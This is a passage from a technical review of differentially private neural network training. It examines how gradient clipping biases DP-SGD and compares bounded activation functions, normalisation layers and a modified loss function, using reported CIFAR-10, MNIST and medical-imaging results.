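The number λ is always positive and lies between 1/4 and 2 times min(1, C/‖g‖), the factor by which clipping would shorten g itself. The first part, λg, points along the true gradient, so a larger learning rate can make up for its reduced length. Only the remainder r can change the step's direction, and the ratio of its length to that of λg is at most 16 · min(s, s²/C)/‖g‖. Koloskova and colleagues had bounded the bias in absolute terms. Here the bound on the remainder shrinks along with the surviving gradient, so it stays useful even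 when clipping removes 99% of every gradient. Gaponov and colleagues needed this property to analyse a private version of Muon, an optimiser whose step depends on the direction of its gradient estimate but not on its length.

When the clipping threshold C is smaller than s and the true gradient g is at least eight times as long as s, at least 15 in 16 examples have gradients within ‖g‖/2 of g, and so within 30° of its direction. After clipping, each of these examples still contributes at least C/3 along g. The remaining examples can subtract at most C each, so the average has a component of at least C/4 along g. When C is larger than s, the argument relies on the deviations from g averaging to zero. They would still cancel after clipping if every example had the same clipping factor, so any remainder comes from differences between the factors, which are small when the deviations are short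 compared with C.

Gaponov and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example in which clipping reverses the step. The gradients 4, −1 and −1 average 2/3, but clipping them with C = 1 changes the average to −1/3. A larger batch would not help, because this batch is already the whole dataset. Adding the same number to all three gradients changes their lengths but not their spread, which is 2.4 in every row below.

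| Gradients | True average | Spread ÷ true average | Clipped average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104, 99, 99 | 100.67 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 1.67 | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| 4.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.17 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4, −1, −1 | 0.67 | 3.5 | −0.33 |

In the top row, which has the longest gradients, clipping removes about 99% of each gradient and the step still points the right way. In the bottom row, two of the three gradients are too short to be clipped, and the step points backwards. The batch (10, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1), which clipping turned by 52°, also has a spread 1.4 times as long as its average.

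Long gradients alone do limited harm. The harm is greater when some gradients grow much longer than others, as can happen for misclassified examples when the weights of a ReLU network grow. A few such gradients can dominate the true average, but after clipping, many short gradients pointing the other way can outweigh them.

Uneven gradient lengths are not always harmful. In the row with gradients 5, 0 and 0, the short gradients do not oppose the long one, so clipping only shrinks the step. Many networks may be in a similar position late in training. If 90% of the examples have gradients near zero, the spread must be at least three times the length of the average, so the bound on the remainder guarantees very little. The MNIST gradients that Chen and colleagues plotted were likewise mostly near zero, with a long tail. For such a network, their argument about clusters explains more than the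 split into λg and r.

The length of the true gradient relative to the spread of per-example gradients also changes during training. At the start, many per-example gradients tend to point in similar directions, so the true gradient is long compared with the spread. As the model nears a solution, the true gradient shrinks, but examples that the model cannot fit keep long gradients that point in different directions. The spread would shrink too if the model fit every example, but private models rarely fit their data that closely.

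### Assumptions that real networks may break

Koloskova et al. and Gaponov et al. assume that one value of s limits the spread for every setting of the weights. The gradients of a ReLU network have no such limit. The bounds can still apply to the weights a particular run passes through, but if gradients explode during that run, s rises and the error floor rises with it.

The convergence proofs also assume that the gradient changes smoothly as the weights change. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump, because ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Koloskova and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the curvature grow with the gradient norm, which suits deep networks better but still rules out jumps. Their proof also needs small steps. In its simplest form, it requires the sharpness to be at most 1/(9η), where η is the learning rate. That limit is about 1.1 at a learning rate of 0.1,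 and Hussain and Fang measured sharpness above 20 in private training at that rate. The factor of 9 may be an artefact of the proof, but real training runs are far outside the range it covers.

Noise can also drown out a clipped average that points the right way, as in the ResNet-18 runs of Watson and colleagues. The split into λg and r describes the average before privacy noise is added, so it holds however large the noise is. Gaponov and colleagues use this split to prove a convergence theorem that limits the noise, but at a typical momentum of 0.9 their best-performing settings exceeded that limit by a factor of about 4 to 27. They did not measure the spread s in their networks, so their experiments do not show how large the remainder r was.

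## Replacing ReLU with bounded activation functions

Clipping does the most harm when some gradients grow much longer than others, and growing activations contribute to this in ReLU networks. One remedy is to use a bounded activation function. In 2020, Papernot and colleagues replaced ReLU with bounded functions and raised the accuracy of private image classifiers by 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points on three datasets. Later experiments showed a similar benefit in other small networks, but not in networks that already had normalisation layers. Some unbounded functions did as well as bounded ones, so bounding the output may matter less than Papernot and colleagues assumed.

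### The tempered sigmoid

Papernot and colleagues used a family of S-shaped functions called tempered sigmoids:

φ(x) = s/(1 + e^(−Tx)) − o.

Here s is the scale (not the gradient spread, for which the letter stood earlier), T is the inverse temperature and o is the offset. The output always lies between −o and s − o. Setting (s, T, o) to (2, 2, 1) gives

2/(1 + e^(−2x)) − 1 = (1 − e^(−2x))/(1 + e^(−2x)).

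Multiplying the numerator and denominator by eˣ gives (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which is tanh. Setting the parameters to (1, 1, 0) gives the logistic sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1.

Every tempered sigmoid is in fact a stretched and shifted tanh:

φ(x) = (s/2)·tanh(Tx/2) + s/2 − o.

The inverse temperature T multiplies a neuron's input, just as larger incoming weights and a larger bias would. The scale multiplies its output, like larger outgoing weights, and the offset has the same effect as a change in the next layer's biases. A network with biases can therefore compute the same functions with any tempered sigmoid, but the three settings change how it trains. For example, doubling T and halving the incoming weights and bias leaves the function unchanged, but doubles the gradients of those parameters and the effect of any noise added to them.

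Papernot and colleagues expected tempered sigmoids to do no worse than ReLU because, in the limit, some of them approximate ReLU on the inputs that occur in training. The approximation can only be rough, because a tempered sigmoid is symmetric about its centre. For inputs between −a and a, it must differ from ReLU by at least a/4 somewhere, and a straight line does no worse. A bias can move the inputs to a more suitable part of the curve, but the curve still cannot reproduce ReLU's sharp corner and long straight section.

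### What the gradient bound covers

To connect the inverse temperature with clipping, Papernot and colleagues derived a bound for a linear classifier. Each example has a feature vector z and a label y, which is +1 or −1, and the classifier has a weight vector θ. The loss is

ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u = yT⟨z, θ⟩.

The number u is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The derivative of ℓ with respect to u is −1/(1 + e^u), and the gradient of u with respect to θ is yTz. By the chain rule,

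‖gradient of ℓ‖ = |T|·‖z‖/(1 + e^u) ≤ |T|·‖z‖.

The gradient norm of a badly misclassified example comes close to this limit. If ‖z‖ is 3 and T is 1, the norm is 0.05 at u = 4 and 2.95 at u = −4. Halving T moves the example at u = −4 to u = −2 and cuts its gradient norm to 1.32.

With k classes, the classifier has one weight vector per class, and softmax turns the scores T⟨z, θₘ⟩ into probabilities qₘ. The gradient for class m is (qₘ − 1)·Tz if m is the correct class and qₘ·Tz otherwise. The factors multiplying Tz are the entries of the output error p − y, whose norm is at most √2, so the whole gradient has norm at most √2·|T|·‖z‖. Bounding each class's gradient separately gives √k·|T|·‖z‖, which is looser when k > 2. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) also uses the √2 bound, but to set how much noise to add to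 the softmax output, since two such outputs are at most √2 apart for any network.

From the binary bound, Papernot and colleagues concluded that a suitable T could keep gradients below the clipping threshold C. For a linear classifier on fixed features, though, adjusting T has no effect that we couldn't get by adjusting C. If we halve both T and C, double the weights and quadruple the learning rate, the scores stay the same and the gradients and noise halve, so each update changes the scores exactly as before. If tempered sigmoids have an advantage over a well-chosen clipping threshold, it must come from the hidden layers.

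The bound does not cover the hidden layers, because it takes the features z they produce as given. Bounded activations limit ‖z‖ and therefore the last layer's gradient, but the hidden layers' gradients also depend on the weights above them, which tanh does not bound. Also, the T in the bound is part of the loss, while the experiments changed T in the hidden layers and left the softmax output unchanged.

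### The 2020 experiments

For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Papernot and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a hidden layer of 32 neurons, about 30,000 weights in total. For CIFAR-10, they used a deeper convolutional network with about 550,000 weights. They kept the networks small because private training adds noise for every weight. With ReLU, these networks matched the best private accuracies published at the time.

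They then trained the same networks with DP-SGD and many combinations of s, T and o. The table shows the average settings of the best-performing tenth on each dataset, with the logistic sigmoid and tanh for comparison. The maximum slope of a tempered sigmoid is sT/4, and its output at x = 0 is s/2 − o.

| Function | s | T | o | Output range | Output at 0 | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
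| Logistic sigmoid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| tanh | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best tenth, MNIST | 1.97 | 2.27 | 1.15 | −1.15 to 0.82 | −0.2 | 1.12 |
| Best tenth, FashionMNIST | 2.27 | 2.61 | 1.28 | −1.28 to 0.99 | −0.1 | 1.48 |
| Best tenth, CIFAR-10 | 1.58 | 3.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 to 0.87 | 0.1 | 1.19 |

All three averages are nearly centred on zero and slightly steeper than tanh. Because every member of the family has the same shape, this was in effect a search for a good scale and centre. Letting the settings differ between layers gave no further improvement.

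Since tanh came close to the best settings and has nothing to tune, Papernot and colleagues adopted it. With every other setting unchanged, it reached 98.0% on MNIST, 85.5% on FashionMNIST and 63.8% on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. They then searched separately for the best number of filters, learning rate, optimiser, batch size and number of epochs for each activation function. The tuned accuracies, all at δ = 10⁻⁵, were:

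| Dataset | ε | ReLU, private | tanh, private | ReLU, not private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.93 | 96.6% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 2.7 | 81.9% | 86.1% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.53 | 61.6% | 66.2% | 76.6% |

Replacing ReLU with a bounded activation function closed more than half of the accuracy gap between private and non-private training on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and just under a third of it on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, about half of the gain over ReLU appeared only after tuning. The benefit was specific to private training. Without privacy, tanh and ReLU both reached 99.0% accuracy on MNIST, and their accuracies on FashionMNIST differed by 0.1 points.

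Papernot and colleagues do not list the clipping threshold among the settings they tuned. ReLU and tanh networks can have gradients of quite different lengths, so a threshold that suits one may not suit the other. Some of ReLU's worse performance could therefore come from an unsuitable threshold.

These accuracies were records in 2020, but training recipes that combine group normalisation, much larger batches and several other changes have since surpassed them. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) reached 81.4%, and Bao and Bindschaedler list 82.5% for a residual network with extra normalisation layers.

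### An independent test with and without group normalisation

Wei and colleagues compared tanh with ReLU on four networks in their DPMLBench benchmark. Tanh generally beat ReLU on SimpleCNN and VGG, which have no normalisation layers, but not on ResNet or InceptionNet, which use group normalisation to rescale groups of channels within each example.

The benchmark reports "utility loss", defined as the percentage of the non-private model's accuracy that the private model loses. The published figures, however, match 100 minus the test accuracy. On that reading, a figure near 90 means that the model was only guessing among ten classes. These are some of the results:

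| Dataset | Network | Group normalisation | ε | Utility loss, ReLU | Utility loss, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SimpleCNN | No | 1 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| MNIST | SimpleCNN | No | 4 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| MNIST | ResNet | Yes | 1 | 11.3 | 18.6 |
| MNIST | ResNet | Yes | 4 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| MNIST | VGG | No | 100 | 13.2 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimpleCNN | No | 1 | 89.1 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | No | 100 | 89.8 | 64.5 |
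| CIFAR-10 | VGG | No | 1,000 | 35.2 | 34.3 |

On MNIST at ε = 4, replacing ReLU with tanh more than halved the loss for SimpleCNN but raised it by about a third for ResNet. SimpleCNN resembles the networks in the 2020 experiments, so its result confirms the original finding. VGG provides weaker evidence because it performed at chance level with both functions at ε = 4 and below, and tanh helped it only at values of ε far too high to protect privacy.

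To test the effect of normalisation within a single network, Wei and colleagues also added group normalisation to SimpleCNN, just before each activation function, and trained it with both ReLU and tanh. Group normalisation improved accuracy overall. With tanh, the improvement shrank as ε rose, and above ε = 10 the network did better without group normalisation. They conclude that combining tanh with group normalisation has a negative effect, but this experiment supports that only for weak privacy, because the combination did better than tanh alone at the values of ε that practitioners usually accept.

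Another weakness of the test is that Wei and colleagues fixed the clipping threshold at 4 for every network and both activation functions. If tanh shortens gradients, as its proponents expect, a lower threshold with less noise would have suited the tanh networks better, and the benchmark may understate their accuracy. Many other settings also came from a search on standard DP-SGD, which uses ReLU. Wei and colleagues split each dataset into four parts to leave data for privacy attacks, so each model trained on fewer images than in the 2020 experiments, and the accuracies from the two studies are not comparable.

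### ReLU with a cap

Tanh differs from ReLU in several ways, including its negative outputs. The capped or bounded ReLU, min(max(0, x), a), differs from ReLU only for inputs above a, so it is a better test of whether bounding alone helps.

Arous and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with C = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 for every activation function. Capping ReLU raised accuracy on all three of their datasets:

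| Dataset | Cap | ε | ReLU | Bounded ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 1.43 | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 3 | 2.7 | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 2.20 | 42.3% | 44.4% |

The ReLU result for FashionMNIST is identical to the one from 2020, at the same ε, so it may not come from a new run. In Arous and colleagues' plots of accuracy against ε, tanh did better still. They attribute the improvement to smaller gradient norms, since a neuron above its cap passes back no error. They show that capping reduced the size of the first layer's activations, but they do not plot gradient norms.

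They also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best settings found so far, to choose the learning rate and cap for bounded ReLU. On MNIST, this gave 83.0% accuracy at ε of about 1.75, compared with 73.7% for a similar search with ReLU. Neither search found good settings, since bounded ReLU reached 96.0% without the search at a smaller ε. On CIFAR-10, both searches reached about 38% accuracy, though bounded ReLU used slightly less privacy budget.

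### Unbounded functions that match tanh

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DPNAS*, let an algorithm design networks for private training. The algorithm assembled small building blocks from a menu of operations, trained the candidates with DP-SGD and learned which choices gave high accuracy. The menu included ReLU, tanh, the logistic sigmoid, a straight-sided version of tanh, no activation function at all, and SELU, the scaled exponential linear unit:

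SELU(x) = λx for x > 0, and λα(eˣ − 1) for x ≤ 0, with λ ≈ 1.05 and α ≈ 1.67.

SELU levels off at about −1.76 for negative inputs but grows without limit for positive ones. In 1,000 networks sampled from the trained algorithm, SELU was the most common activation function. It also consistently beat tanh in the small CIFAR-10 network from the 2020 experiments.

Since SELU is unbounded, Cheng and colleagues doubted that tanh succeeds because its output is bounded. They compared seven activation functions in a small network without normalisation layers. They also tested their best network, which contains group normalisation, with the same activation function throughout. The CIFAR-10 accuracies for both networks appear below. Those for the best network are at ε = 3. Those for the small network seem to be as well, because the tanh result is within 0.2 points of their other result for that network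 at ε = 3.

| Function | Output range | Small network | Searched network with group normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 to ∞ | 51.0% | 66.4% |
| ReLU capped at 6 | 0 to 6 | 53.0% | – |
| ELU (SELU with λ = α = 1) | −1 to ∞ | 57.4% | – |
| SELU | −1.76 to ∞ | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| Leaky ReLU (small slope below zero) | −∞ to ∞ | 59.3% | – |
| tanh | −1 to 1 | 59.2% | 65.3% |
| Hard tanh (x, cut off at −1 and 1) | −1 to 1 | 58.5% | – |
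| Hard tanh in the searched network | −1 to 1 | – | 64.8% |
| Logistic sigmoid | 0 to 1 | – | 58.1% |
| None | −∞ to ∞ | – | 66.8% |

In the small network, capping ReLU raised accuracy by 2 points, about as much as Arous and colleagues found on the same dataset. Among functions that allow negative outputs, bounding made almost no difference, with the three unbounded functions averaging 58.9% and the two bounded ones 58.8%. Allowing negative outputs raised accuracy by about 6 to 8 points, whether or not the function was bounded.

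With group normalisation, ReLU beat tanh by a point, as in the benchmark by Wei and colleagues. Even the network with no activation functions did better than either. It could still learn nonlinear patterns because group normalisation and max pooling (taking the largest value in each small patch) are nonlinear. This network's layout came from a search that favoured SELU, so it may give SELU an advantage.

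Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same networks with 500 different random seeds, and in one comparison the best and worst runs differed by 5.6 points with privacy and 3.6 points without it. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many runs they used for each entry in their comparisons of activation functions. The one-point advantage of SELU over tanh is therefore weak evidence, but the eight-point gap between tanh and ReLU is probably real. Cheng and colleagues also used the private training images in their searches without counting the privacy loss. However, a network layout found on FashionMNIST did almost as well on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the search could use a public dataset instead.

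Remerscheid, Ziller and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothNets*, also favoured SELU over ReLU, the only other activation they compared, after more than 6,000 private training runs on CIFAR-10 with over 100 network designs. Their final design, a wide network with SELU and group normalisation, reached 73.5% accuracy at ε = 7, against 59.8% for ResNet-18. That gap reflects the whole design, not just the activation function, and the reported ε excludes the privacy loss from the search. They suggest that the scale of activations matters especially in DP-SGD, though they have no conclusive explanation for the network's performance.

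### Bounded output, controlled scale or centred output

In these experiments, bounding the activation function is neither necessary nor sufficient for good private accuracy. SELU and leaky ReLU have no upper bound and match tanh. The logistic sigmoid is bounded and differs from tanh only in scale and centre, yet its accuracy was 7 points lower in the network that Cheng and colleagues found. A bound still seems to help a little when nothing else restrains a ReLU network, since capping ReLU raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

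More of the results make sense if private training benefits from anything that keeps activations at a steady size, as tanh does. Group normalisation also does this, which would explain why tanh helped SimpleCNN but not ResNet. Papernot and colleagues observed the threefold growth in activations under ReLU in a network without normalisation layers. If normalisation already prevents that growth, tanh adds little, and its flattening slope still weakens the error passed back to the lower layers.

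SELU fits this explanation only partly. Its constants λ and α keep activations near mean 0 and variance 1 from layer to layer, but only if v, the weight variance times the number of inputs per neuron, stays close to 1. By the earlier estimate, privacy noise alone can push v to about 4 in one layer of a CIFAR-10 network. If the inputs to such a layer have a mean square of 1, its outputs have a mean square of about 3 with SELU and 2 with ReLU. With tanh, the mean square cannot exceed 1. SELU can therefore keep activations steady early in training, but it amplifies them more than ReLU does once v has grown this large.

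Cheng and colleagues instead credit negative outputs, without explaining why they would help. One possible reason involves the average output, which is always above zero for functions with only positive outputs. A layer's gradient norm is proportional to the norm of the activations entering it, so this average adds to the norm that clipping limits. But it is common to all examples, so it does little to tell them apart. If a neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution, ReLU's average output is 0.40, and the square of this average is 32% of the mean squared output. The share is 85% for the logistic sigmoid and zero for tanh. This would fit the logistic sigmoid's poor results and the search by Papernot and colleagues, in which the best settings were all nearly centred on zero.

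None of these explanations easily accounts for leaky ReLU, which did 8 points better than ReLU. Its slope below zero is usually 0.01, which turns an input of −5 into −0.05, so its activations and average output are almost the same as ReLU's. Cheng and colleagues may have used a steeper slope. Another possibility is that noise causes some ReLU neurons to output zero for every example. Those neurons receive no gradient and can recover only by chance, while leaky ReLU always passes some error back.

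Cheng and colleagues and Arous and colleagues mainly compare accuracy, which is not enough to tell whether an activation function helped by reducing information loss from clipping or by making the network less sensitive to noise. Separating these explanations would require training networks using each function with and without normalisation, choosing the clipping threshold separately for each, and recording the per-example gradient norms.

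### Activation functions in recent private networks

Recent work on private image classification has mostly kept ReLU and relied on normalisation. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) uses ReLU with group normalisation in all its residual networks. *TAN Without a Burn* (2022) does the same and studies whether normalisation should come before or after the activation function. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal write only that practitioners sometimes prefer bounded functions. Bao and Bindschaedler re-ran eleven leading techniques, which did not include changing the activation function, and found that four did not fully deliver their claimed improvements in new settings.

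Bounded functions are still used in methods that need a limit for other reasons. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) compares several bounded functions inside a private attention mechanism, which weighs each data record by its relevance to a query. Tanh ranked first overall, and its lead grew as privacy weakened. The comparison does not include ReLU or gradient clipping, so it only informs the choice between bounded functions.

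Tanh is also still used in small networks. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) use group normalisation in large residual networks but tanh in a two-layer network trained privately on features from a large pretrained model.

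## Normalisation layers, loss functions and weight constraints

Bounded activation functions limit only one factor in the gradient, and most of their benefit disappears in networks with normalisation layers. Normalisation layers keep the size of activations steady, a different loss function can limit the output error and the logits, and weight constraints limit how much each layer can amplify a signal. Normalisation has brought the largest gains in accuracy, though part of its benefit may be unrelated to clipping.

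### Why batch normalisation breaks the per-example bound

Until recently, almost every image network used batch normalisation. It subtracts the batch mean from each neuron's pre-activations and divides by the batch standard deviation. Each example's output therefore depends on the other examples in the batch, which undermines the privacy guarantee of DP-SGD.

Suppose a neuron's pre-activations for three examples are 1, 2 and 3. Batch normalisation turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a fourth example with a pre-activation of 10 joins the batch, the first three become −0.85, −0.57 and −0.28. ReLU then outputs zero for the third example, so this neuron passes no error back for it. Clipping limits each example's gradient to length C, but the new example can change every other clipped gradient by up to 2C. In a batch of 600, the sum of clipped gradients could change by about 1,200C instead of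 C.

Batch normalisation also keeps running averages of the means and variances for use after training, and these become part of the released model. Davody, Adelani and colleagues (2020), in *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training*, calculated the noise these averages would need and found that it drastically reduced accuracy. They instead dropped the running averages and added a fixed set of public images to every training and test batch to help compute the normalisation statistics. This preserves the per-example bound only if each private example is normalised using statistics from itself and the public images alone.

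### Group normalisation and weight standardisation

Group normalisation avoids the problem by normalising each example separately. It divides a layer's channels into groups and, within each group, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. For example, pre-activations of 1, 3, 5 and 7 in a group become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Tripling the layer's weights triples the pre-activations but leaves the normalised values the same, so growing weights no longer enlarge the activations.

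The squares of the normalised values in a group of m add up to m, and ReLU can only reduce that total. A layer of n ReLU neurons after group normalisation therefore has an activation norm of at most √n, the same limit as for tanh. Unlike tanh, ReLU does not saturate for positive inputs, because its slope there stays at 1. Group normalisation's learned scale and shift for each channel can raise the norm above √n. Noise alone should barely change a scale that starts at 1, since the earlier estimate for a CIFAR-10 network put the drift at about 0.058 per weight.

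Weight standardisation applies the same idea to the weights. Before each use, it shifts and rescales the weights entering a neuron to have zero mean and a fixed variance. Noise can still enlarge the stored weights, but not the standardised weights that the network uses, so the growth in weight variance estimated earlier would not affect the signal.

Weight standardisation also removes a wasteful part of the gradient, the component due to the average of a neuron's inputs. Standardised weights sum to zero, so adding the same number to every input does not change the pre-activation. If the inputs are 5, 6 and 7, their norm is 10.5, but only their deviations from the average, −1, 0 and 1, contribute to the gradient, and these have norm 1.4. For ReLU outputs from standard normal inputs, removing the average shortens the gradient by about 18%.

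Normalisation also makes a network less sensitive to noise in its weights. Davody and colleagues tested this in non-private training by adding random noise to every weight throughout. With a standard deviation of 1, a fully connected network failed to learn MNIST. With batch or layer normalisation after every trainable layer, it reached about 98% accuracy, almost the same as without noise. On CIFAR-10, noise reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-18, whose last layer is unnormalised, from 93.5% to 86.8%. With that layer normalised too, accuracy fell only to 92.7%.

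They attribute the result to scale invariance. The weights of a normalised network can grow until the noise is small in comparison, without changing the network's output. This growth takes time, and raising the noise from 1 to 10 made training about seven times slower. The delay is a bigger problem for DP-SGD, because every step uses privacy budget and clipping limits how far the weights can move. DP-SGD's noise also accumulates in the weights, while the noise in this test had a fixed size.

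### How much of the gain comes from normalisation

*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, from DeepMind, measured the effect of normalisation and four other techniques. The researchers trained WRN-40-4, a 40-layer residual network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8 and tested it on 5,000 others. They added the techniques one at a time, keeping the clipping norm C at 1 and retuning the learning rate and noise multiplier. Each figure is the median of five runs.

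| Technique added | Validation accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (batch normalisation removed) | 50.8% | – |
| Group normalisation, 16 groups | 66.3% | 15.5 |
| Batch size 4,096 instead of 256 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| 16 augmented copies per image | 78.4% | 7.2 |
| Averaging the weights over recent steps | 79.7% | 1.3 |

Group normalisation produced more than half of the total gain of 28.9 points. The gain from weight standardisation is about as large as the standard deviation between runs, so the evidence for it is much weaker. These figures depend on the order in which the researchers added the techniques.

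Augmentation, which gave the second-largest gain, also affects clipping. The method computes gradients on 16 randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image and averages them before clipping. Each image still contributes one vector of length at most C, so the privacy guarantee does not change. The average is never longer than the longest of the 16 gradients, and it is shorter when they differ, so clipping may remove less. Using a single random copy per image, as ordinary training does, lowered accuracy.

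The table cannot show how much group normalisation helped by reducing information loss. A 40-layer network without normalisation is hard to train even without privacy, and its training accuracy was only 51.2%, about the same as its accuracy on unseen images. Group normalisation may have helped simply by making the network trainable. Separating the two effects would require recording gradient norms and retuning C at each step. Normalised networks can still have large gradient norms. In the ResNet-18 runs of Watson and colleagues, private training with group normalisation produced larger gradient norms than ordinary training.

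Another experiment at DeepMind suggests that normalisation layers are not essential if something else keeps signals at a steady size. A 50-layer residual network designed to work without them, with weight standardisation in its convolutional layers, reached 32.4% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8. The best earlier private result without extra data was 6.9%, from a smaller network with a weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 13.2). The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gain to weight standardisation.

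### Whether the techniques work elsewhere

Bao and Bindschaedler re-ran eleven techniques, and the DeepMind recipe was one of the seven that held up fully. Their baseline, the 16-layer network WRN-16-4, already contained group normalisation, so they tested only the rest of the recipe. Those remaining parts raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 71.7% to 77.8% at ε = 8, but the gain shrank to 3.3 points at ε = 1 and 0.2 points at ε = 0.1.

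The position of the normalisation layers mattered at every privacy level. *TAN Without a Burn* had proposed changing the order of normalisation and activation within each block, and Bao and Bindschaedler compared four orders:

| Main path | Shortcut | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, then normalisation | ReLU, then normalisation | 71.7% | 52.8% | 32.2% |
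| Normalisation, then ReLU | Normalisation, then ReLU | 65.7% | 43.1% | 25.6% |
| Normalisation, then ReLU | ReLU, then normalisation | 66.9% | 44.7% | 29.5% |
| ReLU, then normalisation | Normalisation, then ReLU | 74.1% | 53.0% | 32.6% |

Applying ReLU before normalisation on the main path was better by 3 to 10 points, possibly because normalising last centres the next layer's inputs on zero, which removes the shared average that lengthens gradients. However, Bao and Bindschaedler summarise the original finding as favouring normalisation before ReLU, so one of the two descriptions must be mistaken.

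More normalisation did not always help. ScaleNorm, an additional normalisation layer after each residual block, raised baseline accuracy by 1 point, less than the standard deviation between its runs. Combined with the best layer order, it lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 73.0%. Bao and Bindschaedler list it as one of the four techniques whose gains did not carry over reliably.

In January 2026, Mokhtari and colleagues compared group normalisation with data normalisation at ε = 3 on CIFAR-10, EyePACS (retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease) and CheXpert (chest X-rays). Their network placed trainable convolutional layers on top of a ScatterNet, which extracts image features using fixed filters. Data normalisation subtracts each feature channel's mean over the training set and divides by its standard deviation. Those statistics come from private data, so the method has to estimate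 them with noise, which uses some of the privacy budget.

| Dataset | Measure | No normalisation | Best group normalisation | Data normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 55.2% | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| EyePACS | AUC | 57.1 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| CheXpert | AUC | 79.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |

AUC is given as a percentage here, so 50 is no better than guessing. Data normalisation gained 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on EyePACS, but neither method gained as much as 2 on CheXpert.

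The product formula may explain why data normalisation works so well here. The gradient norm of the first learned layer is proportional to the norm of its input features. If a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean accounts for 99% of its mean square. Most of the gradient's norm would then come from a component common to all images, and clipping would also shrink the small part that distinguishes them. Subtracting the mean removes the common component before clipping.

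Mokhtari and colleagues observed that data normalisation did best in four experiments whose models had especially long gradients before clipping. The best clipping threshold in those experiments was 10, the highest they tried. They take this as a sign that data normalisation handles long gradients well. The evidence is indirect, since they compare final performance, not gradient lengths, with and without normalisation. A threshold above 10 might have suited these models better.

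When small classifiers were trained on features from large pretrained models, normalisation improved results for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and medical dataset. The two exceptions were two-layer tanh networks on CheXpert, which fits the evidence that tanh and normalisation have partly the same effect.

The rest of the recipe worked less well on medical images. With the ScatterNet, weight standardisation raised CheXpert's AUC from 81.5 to 82.1 but lowered EyePACS's from 66.2 to 65.8. Augmented copies lowered both. Even on CIFAR-10, the steps after data normalisation added less than a point to the 68.3% already reached, whereas the steps after group normalisation had added 13 points in the DeepMind experiment. The larger batch may have hurt because Mokhtari and colleagues kept the number of epochs at 20, leaving a quarter as many steps. EyePACS, with about 35,000 training images, already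 had few steps.

The ScatterNet itself suits strong privacy better than weak privacy. When Bao and Bindschaedler compared it with the DeepMind recipe on CIFAR-10, it was more accurate at ε = 1 (60.9% against 56.8%) but less accurate at ε = 8 (72.4% against 78.7%).

### A loss function designed for private training

Normalisation leaves the logits free to grow, because the output layer usually has no normalisation after it. Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot tried to prevent the growth of logits and weights by replacing cross-entropy with a combination of three terms. For each example, the loss is

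α·F + (1 − α)·S + ((1 − α)/β)·R.

- S is the squared error, half the sum of the squared differences between the logits and their targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
- F is the focal loss, −(1 − q)^γ · ln q, where q is the probability given to the correct class. With γ = 0, it is ordinary cross-entropy.
- R adds up the mean squared pre-activation of each hidden layer.

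The weight α is a logistic sigmoid of the current epoch minus a chosen threshold epoch, and it rises from near 0 to near 1 during training. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 7, so α was about 0.001 at the start, 0.5 at epoch 7 and 0.95 at epoch 10. Squared error therefore dominates early, when the network learns the easy examples, and focal loss dominates later. DP-SGD clips the gradient of the whole loss as usual, so the privacy analysis does not change.

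Shahin Shamsabadi and Papernot compared this loss with cross-entropy in the tanh networks from 2020, at C = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the best of five runs with ε below 3 reached 63.2%, against 59.8% for cross-entropy. The improvement closes a fifth of the gap between cross-entropy and the non-private accuracy of 76.6%. The new loss had its largest lead under stronger privacy, with 55.4% against 45.9% for ε below 1.5. A t-test over five random seeds gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶. The researchers tuned the three settings of the new loss but took the other settings from an earlier search with cross-entropy, so the tuning does not clearly favour either loss.

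#### What the focal loss does to gradient lengths

Relative to cross-entropy, the focal loss multiplies an example's whole gradient by

(1 − q)^γ − γ·q·(1 − q)^(γ−1)·ln q.

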